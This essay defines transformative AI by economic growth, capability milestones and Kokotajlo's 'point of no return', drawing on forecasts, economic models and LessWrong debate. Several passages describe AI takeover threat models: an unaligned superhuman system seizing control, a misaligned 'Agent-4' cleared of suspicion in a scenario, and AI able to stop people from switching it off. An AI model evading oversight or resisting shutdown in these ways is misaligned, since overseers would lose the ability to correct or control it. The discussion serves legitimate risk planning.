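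These problems are more serious for the lower thresholds. An error of one or two percentage points could hide a tripling of TFP growth, but it could not make 30 percent growth look ordinary. If GWP grew by 20 percent a year for six years, the economy would triple, while a reported rate of 5 percent a year would imply that it had grown by only a third. An error that large is hard to imagine unless most of the gains came as free services or improvements in quality. Erdil and Besiroglu guard against such an error by requiring statistical agencies to measure output, including the value of new products, at least as well as those in leading economies do now.

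GWP can miss the effects of technology that its owners keep off the market, and better statistics would not fix this. If a government used its most capable system only to plan military operations, GWP would include roughly what the government spent on it, however much the system changed the balance of power. A company could also use a system only for its own research, with little effect on output until products appeared. Regulation could also hold growth down. Erdil and Besiroglu think it could prevent a tenfold acceleration, although this would generally require lasting global coordination. Cotra's condition avoids some of these problems, since a hidden or restricted system could still meet her definition. Kokotajlo objects more broadly to using growth as a measure for planning, because the point of no return may come before growth speeds up.

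A world average can also hide rapid growth in the leading countries. If a country that produces a tenth of the world's output suddenly begins to grow by 50 percent a year while everyone else continues at 3 percent, world growth in the first year is only 7.7 percent. It passes 20 percent in year 6 and 30 percent in year 8. By the end of year 8, the country's economy is more than 25 times its original size and accounts for about 69 percent of world output. Anyone who wanted to influence how that country used its new wealth and power would probably have had to act years before GWP showed explosive growth.

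Forecasters could apply the same threshold to each large economy separately, which would give an earlier warning. But they would have to decide which economies are large enough to count, because a small country can grow very quickly for reasons unrelated to technology, such as a discovery of oil.

### The case for growth definitions

Despite these weaknesses, growth definitions have an advantage over those based on historical comparison or irreversible change because people can check whether they have been met. Statistical agencies already measure output in most of the world, so a forecast of 30 percent GWP growth by 2040 will turn out to be right or wrong. Someone who predicts a change "as profound as the industrial revolution" can always say that it has begun but its importance is not yet clear, or that a large change was not large enough.

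This advantage depends on fixing the details beforehand. A forecaster who predicted only "explosive growth" could later argue about whether a rebound counted or whether the statistics had missed the real gains. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition settles both questions, but Cotra's is more open to reinterpretation because it relies on an estimate of what would happen if people used AI wherever it was profitable.

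Like Karnofsky's definitions, growth definitions don't specify what kind of AI would cause the change. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who proposed the TFP threshold, instead describe AI by its capabilities. They asked contributors to assume something like a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. This description is easier to picture than a growth rate, but it is less specific about how much the economy would change.

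Economic theory also supports a definition based on growth, because it explains why AI might raise growth so much. Human labour is probably the only major input that an economy cannot readily expand as it gets richer, according to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of their paper. Extra wealth lets a country build more factories but doesn't quickly give it more workers. If AI systems could do the same work as people, investment could expand the workforce too. The extra output would then pay for more AI workers, who would raise output further.

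Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, build their definition on this idea. They call AI transformative if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. In the simplest case, machines can do everything that workers do, and output is

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are how productive each is. Because machines can build more machines, *A* is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. *K* can then grow without any increase in *L*, and workers' share of income falls towards zero.

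Land and other natural resources would slow this process. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which resources receive 5 percent of income and automation raises capital's share from 33 to 95 percent. With a fixed number of workers, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by one minus capital's share. The divisor falls from 0.67 to 0.05, so growth becomes about 13 times as fast. An economy that had grown by 2 percent a year would eventually grow by about 27 percent, which is within Cotra's range. This separate argument somewhat supports her threshold, though the result depends heavily on the 5 percent share. If resources received 20 percent instead, growth would rise only to about 7 percent.

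*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar range with a different argument. If machines did all the work, output growth could rise towards the growth rate of the world's computing power, which the paper puts at 20 to 30 percent a year historically. The match with ten times today's growth seems partly coincidental, since computing power could accumulate faster or slower in future.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what it would take to pass 30 percent in a simple model with no technological progress at all. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost of an AI system that does one worker's job is at most

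$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the fraction of output that the economy saves and invests. From the prices of computer hardware in 2023 and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, they put the cost at about $15,000. An economy would then need to save about 20 percent of its output, which Western countries have done in the past. The estimate is rough. It leaves out robots, and it assumes that equipment wears out slowly. If AI hardware and other capital lost about 30 percent of their value each year, the economy would have to save about 40 percent, a rate that some East Asian countries have reached. Still, the model turns a disagreement about explosive growth into narrower ones about costs and savings, on which people can collect evidence.

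The same theory suggests a problem with the TFP threshold. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, the economy can grow very fast just by adding machines that are no more productive than existing ones. The growth formula would attribute nearly all of that growth to capital. TFP might rise when the machines are first introduced, but its growth could then fall towards zero while output kept growing at 30 percent a year. An economist who watched only TFP might conclude that the transformation was over. Labour's share of income would be a more reliable sign, because in this model it keeps falling as long as the number of machines grows faster than the number of workers.

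## Definitions by capability, and how long growth takes to follow

A forecaster can also define transformative AI by what it can do, without referring to growth. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky asked when AI would be able to automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress. He called such AI PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It could be one system or many working together.

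Karnofsky chose this capability because so much else could follow from it. Scientific progress is limited by how fast people can come up with new ideas, and it takes decades to raise and train another scientist. A company that had built an AI scientist could run as many copies as its computers allowed, and some of the copies could work on better AI. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about half by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. AI would meet the PASTA definition as soon as it could do the research, even if the first new drug or battery was still years from sale.

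AGI is broader, since it covers law, teaching and management as well as research, but it includes only cognitive work, so an AI could qualify without being able to fix a roof. Korinek and colleagues classify about 62 percent of American workers as having cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), so AGI without capable robots would be largely unable to do more than a third of jobs.

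Forecasters also disagree about which humans AI has to match. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, machines only had to beat the median human. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, uses "AGI" for AI that can match the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. AI could outperform most lawyers for years before it outperformed the best ones.

The group also forecasts narrower milestones. One is the "automated coder", which exists once the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The company doesn't have to dismiss anyone, so AI could reach this milestone with no effect on employment. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell when AI had reached it, because the definition rests on a choice that no company is likely to face. The "superhuman AI researcher" is a more demanding milestone. Lifland,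 Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.

### How close AI is to these milestones

By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of AI research. Anthropic published a graph of how far it had automated its research and development tasks over time. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and found that it would lead to a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, even without counting further speed-up from automation.

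Progress also depends on research taste, the judgement researchers use to choose promising experiments. In August, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this. The test covered only tasks whose results people could check, so it is weaker evidence about open-ended research.

The best measurement of the overall effect comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current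 acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

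METR's estimate had a large effect on forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group's favourite method was to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. At that rate, uplift minus one would rise from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

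The result depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody knows well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that METR thought had underestimated the benefit. An internal Anthropic survey in April gave an average of 4, though employees may well have overestimated the uplift. With the same doubling time and endpoint, an uplift of 1.04 would put the automated coder 44 months away, and an uplift of 4 would put it 13 months away. The group's two other methods, which extrapolated AI companies' revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. But the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

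In November, five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If they are right, the 24-year-old could have held a doctorate for less than a year when AI passes the most demanding of these milestones.

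The group had not expected anything like METR's figure. It calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of its model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. In August, the group had judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario, but METR's figures implied that the acceleration had come five months earlier than in that scenario. Since the forecast changed this much in three months, it could also change back.

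Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the group read too much into METR's findings. The findings concern AI that speeds up AI research. They do not address the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to AI that is excellent at everything, which people who expect AGI to take a long time usually doubt. For example, developers might need data from other fields, which could be slow to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused part of the acceleration. The first objection seems logically strong to me, but it gives no reason to think that the next step will in fact be slow.

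In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and warns against plans that fail if one arrives later. He also lists as separate forecasts the time until AI has some capability and the time until it has some effect on the physical world.

### Why growth lags behind capability

The diffusion lag is the delay between when an AI capability first exists and when it visibly affects the economy. If an AI system could do all the desk work of a structural engineer, several things would still have to happen before anyone got more or cheaper buildings.

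**Cost.** The system has to be cheaper than the engineer. In Korinek and colleagues' model, firms give a task to AI only if it costs less per unit of work than a person does. An AI company may find it worthwhile to use an expensive new system heavily when few engineering firms would. Prices for a given capability tend to fall, so cost may delay adoption by only a year or two.

**Adoption.** Firms then have to use the system for more than a few tasks. US Census Bureau surveys found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32 percent if larger employers count for more. Korinek and colleagues think these figures overstate how much work involves AI, because firms that adopt it use it for few tasks and only some of the time. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14 percent of the work in the American economy, by a conservative measure, and that people used it for about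 a tenth of that, or roughly 1.4 percent of all work.

**Complementary investment.** An engineering firm that gets its drawings in an hour instead of a month gains little if the rest of the project takes as long as before. The economic historian Paul David described the same problem with factory electrification. Many factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt their factories to suit. American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened.

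Even when AI makes designing a building fast and nearly free, the supply of builders, cranes and cement still limits how many buildings go up. AI also needs data centres, chips and power stations, which take years to build.

Regulation can delay growth even after AI systems are capable of the work. A city may require a licensed human engineer to sign building plans, and the planning office may take as long as before to approve them. Other industries face longer delays. An AI system might design a drug in a week, but the company would still need years of clinical trials to show that the drug is safe and effective.

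These delays overlap, so the lag is shorter than their sum. AI can also shorten some of them, though it has much less power to shorten a clinical trial or a legislative session. A more capable system may need less help from the firm that adopts it, and it could plan the reorganisation or write the software that connects it to the firm's records. Suppose one capability arrives in 2028 and takes ten years to affect output, while a more advanced one arrives in 2031 and takes four. The later capability would affect output in 2035, three years before the earlier one. Economic effects could also arrive closer together than the capabilities that caused them.

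### Two kinds of takeoff

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson distinguished capability takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly its effects on the world grow.

His main estimate was for capability takeoff, the time between AI readily being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and readily being able to do all of them. "Readily" meant that using AI for a task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. The definition therefore allows for a short diffusion lag, but does not require organisations to have made the changes.

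In Davidson's model, developers spend more on computing power as AI becomes more valuable, and use it to train more capable systems. Those systems take over part of chip design and algorithm research. Better chips and algorithms make the next systems more capable, so progress speeds up between the two milestones even if the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first.

In 2023, Davidson's median estimate for the length of capability takeoff was about three years, with about a one in four chance that it would take less than one. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project revised a similar model to include the time it takes to train a new system before an improved algorithm helps, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Halstead, one of its forecasters, also allowed for delays that a simple mathematical model might miss, and gave a 25 percent chance that they would stretch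 the period from an automated coder to AGI to at least six months.

If capability takeoff took six months, AI could go from writing most of an AI company's code to outdoing experts in every field while most other firms were still negotiating contracts for the previous version. Six months is also very little time to build a power station, so growth statistics for that year might look ordinary. This delay between capability and growth might or might not give people more time to act.

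### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Anthropic's research institute published scenarios by Korinek and colleagues that show how much growth a given amount of AI might produce. Their model treats the American economy as a large collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. AI can replace the worker on a task or help the worker do it faster.

AI's effect on productivity depends mostly on three numbers: the share of all work that AI could help with, the fraction of that work for which people actually use it, and how much more productive it makes them. Capability and diffusion are separate inputs that this model multiplies, so very capable AI has little effect if few people use it.

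| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth a year (1% without AI) | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
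| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The three inputs (capability, adoption and usefulness) are between 2.5 and about 3.5 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the gain in GDP over its path without AI is about twenty times as large. Fairly small disagreements about the inputs can therefore lead to a very large disagreement about growth.

The extreme scenario would be transformative by one growth measure but not by another. In it, the American economy grows more than three times as fast as it did in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, but still too slowly to meet Cotra's threshold. Total factor productivity, however, grows about seven times as fast as it would without AI, which easily passes the threshold that Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed.

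Cotra's threshold also applies to the whole world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market prices, so if every other country kept growing at 3 percent, gross world product would grow by only about 6 percent. But Cotra asked how fast growth would be if people used AI wherever it was profitable, whereas in this scenario they use it for only 60 percent of the work it could help with. With full use, the same AI might come much closer to her threshold.

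The model leaves out several things that could make growth faster, including advances in robotics, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030. It also has no feedback loop in which AI research produces better AI that automates more tasks. The pace of AI progress is an assumed input, so any self-improvement has to be included in it. AI does speed up the discovery of new ideas in the model, but even in the extreme scenario this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, partly because physical tasks slow research. Korinek and colleagues think this figure is probably a lower bound. The model omits much of the mechanism that matters most to someone who expects transformation to come from PASTA.

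The model also excludes catastrophes, political reactions, financial crises, and recessions in which people who lose their jobs stop spending, all of which could slow growth.

Today's statistics are little help in telling the scenarios apart, because almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues note that the muted effects on employment so far are consistent both with AI that will never matter much to the economy and with the very beginning of an extreme scenario.

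### What economists expect

Many economists expect AI to become far more capable without much change in growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It asked how capable AI would be in 2030 and what would happen to the American economy.

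The survey asked economists and AI experts to judge scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories and finish coding tasks that would take a person five days, and robots can do basic chores. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers and runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots do every task in autonomous factories. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance of being closest to the truth in 2030 and the rapid one 14 percent. AI experts gave the two a combined 62 percent, close to the economists' 61 percent.

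Yet the economists' median forecast for GDP growth was only 2.5 percent a year. Under rapid progress, the median rose to 3.5 percent, a rate the United States last sustained for a decade between 1992 and 2001. By 2050, the extra percentage point would make the economy 25 percent larger. Even the top of the economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress was 7 percent.

They expected larger changes elsewhere, many of which growth figures would not show. Under rapid progress, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, and AI would cause about half of the fall. The richest tenth of Americans would own 80 percent of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

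When asked for their reasons, some economists pointed to the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration. Some thought that rapid progress might reduce output by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so before.

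These reasons explain a low forecast for 2030 much better than one for 2050. A scenario with capable robots in 2030 may include only a few of them, and nobody could build enough within months to transform the economy. But twenty years is long enough to build many factories. If robots and AI could do nearly all the work in them, Trammell and Korinek's theory suggests that growth would speed up a great deal. For a low 2050 forecast to be right, something would have to prevent this for two decades. The lack of a precedent is weak evidence here, because no economy has ever had machines that could replace most of its workers.

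Survey respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to make scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh political and demographic problems. A reader who commented on the institute's summary objected that economists treat AI as a way to speed up existing work, when firms could use robots to redesign whole warehouses and factories built around human shifts. For either reason, growth could follow AI sooner than it followed electricity, though it would not necessarily be explosive.

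So far, any effect of AI on economy-wide productivity should be small, because people use it for so little of their work. Building data centres also adds to GDP, but by much less than the amount spent if the country imports the chips and other equipment.

If AI is used in only 1.4 percent of work and makes that work 35 percent more productive, the total gain is less than half a percent, spread over several years. Economists would struggle to distinguish that from ordinary variation, so growth figures that show no clear effect are poor evidence about what AI can do.

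### When growth never catches up

The gap between capability and growth could also be permanent. Governments might keep AI out of large parts of the economy indefinitely. Even without such restrictions, the gap might never close if AI mastered cognitive work but robots remained bad at physical work.

Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks complement one another, so that a great deal of one is a poor substitute for another. More architectural drawings are of limited use without more builders. In a simplified version of their model, where labour is the only input and any worker can do any task, suppose that AI does a share *s* of all tasks at no cost. Output then rises by a factor of

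1 / (1 − *s*)²

Part of the rise comes from workers moving to the remaining tasks, and the rest from people using more of whatever AI has made abundant. If AI did all cognitive work, *s* would be about 0.62 and output would rise about sevenfold. After that, growth would again depend on the tasks that still needed people.

The growth rate would depend on the diffusion lag. If the sevenfold rise took ten years, the economy would grow about 22 percent a year, just inside Cotra's range. If it took thirty, growth would be less than 7 percent a year. The calculation leaves out robots and any acceleration of research, either of which could raise growth much further. Without them, and with a thirty-year lag, transformative AI would arrive at the start of the thirty years under a capability definition, but never under a definition that requires 20 percent growth.

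## The point of no return and what it is relative to

A forecast of growth or capability does not give the 24-year-old the date of the point of no return for people trying to reduce AI risk. That point could pass while humans still appeared to be in charge. Kokotajlo gave three examples in the 2020 essay that proposed planning around this date.

Suppose a company has built a superhuman AI system but not released it, and nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon finish systems of their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Once the rivals release their systems, only the first company's system would be powerful enough to oppose them, and it is no safer. AI might take years to win control of the world, but people would already have no way to prevent this.

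Kokotajlo's next example needs much weaker AI. Companies have built many narrow systems into the economy, and the systems are improving much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. The systems make so much money that proposals to slow down, or to keep AI out of positions of power, meet overwhelming political opposition. People who care about the risks wish they had done more research earlier, or started a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

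In the last example, AI is good at little except persuasion. Factions with more money and data use it to dominate public debate, which becomes so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risks seriously. Alternatively, the people working on AI risk fall out with each other or get worse at figuring out what is true.

The example of the unreleased system is the most convincing, because the loss of options follows almost directly from the description. But it assumes that no government could step in and halt the rivals. The example of profitable AI depends on political opposition staying strong, which it often doesn't. The persuasion example probably requires tools far stronger than those needed to build a large conspiracy movement, since people still manage to pass laws despite plenty of ideological strife.

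The three examples also require very different capabilities, so no single AI milestone marks the point of no return. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* treats the point of no return and faster economic growth as separate effects of AI capabilities, either of which might come first.

### The last day to launch a rocket

Kokotajlo supports his argument with a remark by Toby Ord. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#72*; Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained his estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of losing its long-term potential this century. His estimate included extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation, as well as cases such as climate change, where the worst effects might come long after people could have prevented them. He wanted to focus on "the time when you can do something about it"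 rather than the time of the event.

For an asteroid, for example, the critical date is the last one on which people could launch a mission to deflect it or start storing enough food to survive the impact. By Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens then, even though nobody has died.

But the last date for deflecting an asteroid can differ from the last date for storing food. While writing *The Precipice*, Ord learned that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has about a thousand times the mass of one 1 kilometre across, so it is about a thousand times harder to push off course. If astronomers found such an asteroid heading for Earth, it would already be too late to deflect it with existing methods, but people might still have years to store food.

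Kokotajlo later distinguished points of no return caused by AI from those with other causes, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. Forecasts of AI progress concern only the first kind, but someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should consider both. Ord's estimates suggest that the other causes matter little over a few years. He put the risk from unaligned AI this century at one in ten, which leaves roughly 7 percent for everything else. Spread evenly over the century, that would be about 0.4 percent during a six-year doctorate. But these figures cover only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers, and a nuclear war that people did recover from could still end a career in AI safety.

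### A falling ball and a net

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, raised the main objection to the concept in the discussion of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. The commenter agreed that the time to prevent something comes before it happens, but complained that Kokotajlo wrote about the point of no return as if it were a fact about the world, when it exists only relative to a class of interventions.

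The commenter asked when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground. The answer depends on what is available to stop it. Ignoring air resistance, a ball dropped from a 100-metre tower lands after about 4.5 seconds, and its speed after *t* seconds is 9.8*t* metres a second. Suppose the only way to stop it is a net that breaks if the ball is moving too fast. A net that can hold the ball at up to 20 metres a second must catch it within about 2 seconds, and one that can hold it at up to 40 must catch it within about 4.1 seconds.

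The commenter added that it would therefore be odd to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because the point of no return depends on the net. The 24-year-old has the same problem. If the doctorate would make her a much better researcher, she might be able to help at a stage when an engineer without that training could not. She therefore needs two dates for the point of no return, one with the doctorate and one without.

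Climate scientists have calculated points of no return that depend on the intervention in this way. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) define the term as the latest year in which governments can start cutting emissions and still have a chosen probability of keeping warming in 2100 below a target. They ran a simplified climate model for many starting years and policies, with random variation to represent scientific uncertainty.

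| Warming limit in 2100 | Yearly rise in share of renewable energy | Accepted chance of failure | Large-scale removal of CO₂ from the air | Latest year to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 2 points | 33% | no | 2035 |
| 2°C | 5 points | 33% | no | 2045 |
| 2°C | 2 points | 33% | yes | 2042 |
| 2°C | 2 points | 5% | no | 2022 |
| 1.5°C | 2 points | 33% | no | no time left in 2018 |
| 1.5°C | 2 points | 33% | yes | 2026 |

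On these figures, a government in late 2026 that will accept a one in three chance of missing the 2°C target has about nine years left, while one that will accept only a one in 20 chance ran out of time four years ago. The deadlines differ only because the two governments tolerate different levels of risk. Aengenheyster and colleagues could calculate these dates because physics constrains how carbon dioxide warms the planet. Nobody has a comparable model of how research or legislation reduces the risk from AI, so any date for AI will be much rougher.

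The point of no return can also depend on how far ahead planners are able to act. *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) uses the term "intervention time horizon" for the period in which people can still affect whether a social system tips into a new state. It suggests considering only processes with a horizon of about ten years, because this is arguably as far ahead as people and political institutions can act in practice.

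*Enough about AI timelines* argues that small changes in forecasts rarely matter to anyone with a strong intervention, such as campaigning to pause AI development. That seems right as long as the campaign has plenty of time. But a pause needs public support, which takes years to build, so even its advocates need to know roughly how long they have.

### Losing influence by degrees

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with the commenter but had not made the mistake. His essay defined the point of no return relative to a "we", meaning a group or even a single person whose present influence over the future could fall drastically.

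The commenter wasn't satisfied and had a deeper objection, arguing that real-world influence is so complicated that there is probably no identifiable moment when people lose it. Finding such a moment would be surprising and would need an explanation. The commenter also argued that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the chances to avoid disaster are already gone, with some lost when OpenAI was founded and others in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. Kokotajlo had mentioned that influence might fade over several years and that the decline might have already started, but the commenter thought he had treated this gradual loss, the normal case, as an afterthought.

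Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against the influence "we" have now. By this definition, the point of no return can't already have passed. It comes when most of the influence people still have is gone, however much they had five years ago. He doubted that a paragraph explaining that the date is relative would have improved the essay much, since most readers already knew this.

Another participant suggested reading the single date as a toy model, meant to distinguish the ability to prevent something from the thing itself. The commenter replied that an author who uses a toy model should say so, and Kokotajlo offered to label it as one if he revised the essay.

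The reply deals with the complaint about the past, and it suits a planner, who can only use the influence she has now. It doesn't show that influence will fall suddenly enough for one date to describe the loss, and whether it does could differ between scenarios. In a later LessWrong discussion, *AI timelines and points of no return*, one participant placed the point of no return at a fairly precise moment in the AI-takeover ending of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, when humans clear a misaligned system called Agent-4 of suspicion. But the participant thought the point would have come earlier if nobody had ever caught Agent-4, with decisions such as spending too little computing power on alignment checks. Those decisions would have looked routine at the time.

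### A formal version

The following simple mathematical illustration, which does not come from Kokotajlo or his critics, shows what someone has to specify before a date for the point of no return means anything.

Let *I*(*t*) be the largest reduction in risk, in percentage points, that a named actor can achieve by starting at time *t*. For a chosen share *s* of today's value, *I*(0), the point of no return is the time after which *I*(*t*) stays below *s* × *I*(0).

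"Can achieve" has to mean something the actor could realistically find and carry out. One participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that, in the loosest sense of the phrase, there is almost never a point of no return, because anyone could happen to type in the source code of a safe superintelligence.

Suppose that influence halves every *h* years. Then

*I*(*t*) = *I*(0) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

and the point of no return comes after

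*T* = *h* × log₂(1/*s*)

years. If influence halves every three years, a share of 50 percent puts the point of no return 3 years away, and a share of 10 percent puts it about 10 years away.

| Influence halves every | 50% share | 25% share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 3 years | 3 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 20 years | 33 years |

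Whether the date is useful, which the commenter doubts, depends on how quickly influence declines. If influence collapses within months, people who choose very different shares still get dates less than a year apart, so it makes sense to speak of one point of no return. The choice of share can move the date by more than twenty years if influence fades over decades.

Measuring against today's influence also means that the point of no return can move later each time someone recalculates it. Suppose a group could cut the risk by 8 percentage points if it started in 2026, by 4 if it started in 2029 and by 2 if it started in 2032. If the point of no return is when the group has lost half its influence, the group calculates in 2026 that it will come in 2029. If it waits until 2029 and recalculates with its smaller influence as the baseline, the answer is 2032. The group could repeat this indefinitely,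 always finding the deadline three years away while its influence shrank towards zero. To avoid this, the group has to fix the baseline once or choose an absolute threshold, such as one percentage point, which it would reach in 2035.

The date also depends on who is acting. The next table gives invented figures for the influence of three actors over time, with each actor's influence today set at 100.

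| Years from now | AI safety researcher | Legislature | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 63 | 40 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 180 | 90 |
| 6 | 25 | 120 | 5 |
| 8 | 16 | 30 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| **Falls below 50 for good** | year 3 | between years 6 and 8 | between years 4 and 6 |

The researcher's influence fades steadily as companies settle on their designs and AI does more of the research. The company keeps nearly all of its influence until year 5, because it can keep its dangerous system switched off. In year 5 it releases the system, other people copy it and run it themselves, and the company can then do very little.

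The legislature's influence drops in year 2 because a majority opposed to any regulation has taken office. After an election and some alarming accidents, it can do more than it can today. By year 8, the state depends so heavily on AI companies that few laws the companies oppose would have much effect. The drop in year 2 does not last, so it is not the point of no return, but nobody could have been sure of that at the time. People can identify the point of no return as it passes only by forecasting the rest of the curve.

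The figures show only how each actor's influence changes, and the actors start with different amounts of it. If the legislature could cut the risk by 5 percentage points today and the researcher by a thousandth of a point, the legislature could still reduce the risk far more in year 8 than the researcher ever could. The 24-year-old might therefore change her date by changing employers. A researcher whose work no longer affects how companies build AI might still be useful advising the legislature.

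### When influence grows

Kokotajlo's examples all involve people losing influence, but people can also gain it as they learn more about a danger. The history of asteroid research in Ord's interview shows how quickly this can happen. It was only in 1960 that scientists confirmed that asteroids cause impact craters, and the theory that one killed the dinosaurs dates from 1980. Researchers then won bipartisan support in the US Congress for a programme to find dangerous asteroids. By 2020, astronomers had found about 95 percent of the asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across that pass near Earth.

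Someone who wanted to reduce the risk from asteroids in 1950 could have done almost nothing, despite starting early. They would not have known what to look for, and nobody would have paid for the telescopes. Similarly, an AI safety researcher can run experiments on today's systems that nobody, including Wiener, could have run in 1960.

Public attention can have a similar effect. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in three if people kept mostly ignoring the risks, but his overall estimate was one in six. He expected that as AI and biotechnology matured, near misses and other signs of their power would push people to respond. If he is right, governments will be able to do more about AI in some later year than they could in 2020. This gives the 24-year-old a reason not to assume that her influence will only decline, although governments could gain influence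 without her gaining any.

Gains of this kind make it harder to say when a loss is final. The essay that prompted *AI timelines and points of no return* separates a "hard" point, when AI systems become able to stop people from switching them off, from a "soft" one, when people could still switch them off in theory but no longer have the political will. A commenter objected that geopolitical will, though absent now, might appear later and then disappear again, so it is unclear in what sense there is no return. The essay's writer replied that the soft point means a more extreme state, in which AI interests have captured so much that no independent will to govern remains. This answers the objection, but it makes the soft point much harder to reach, because it is not enough that governments don't want to regulate AI this year.

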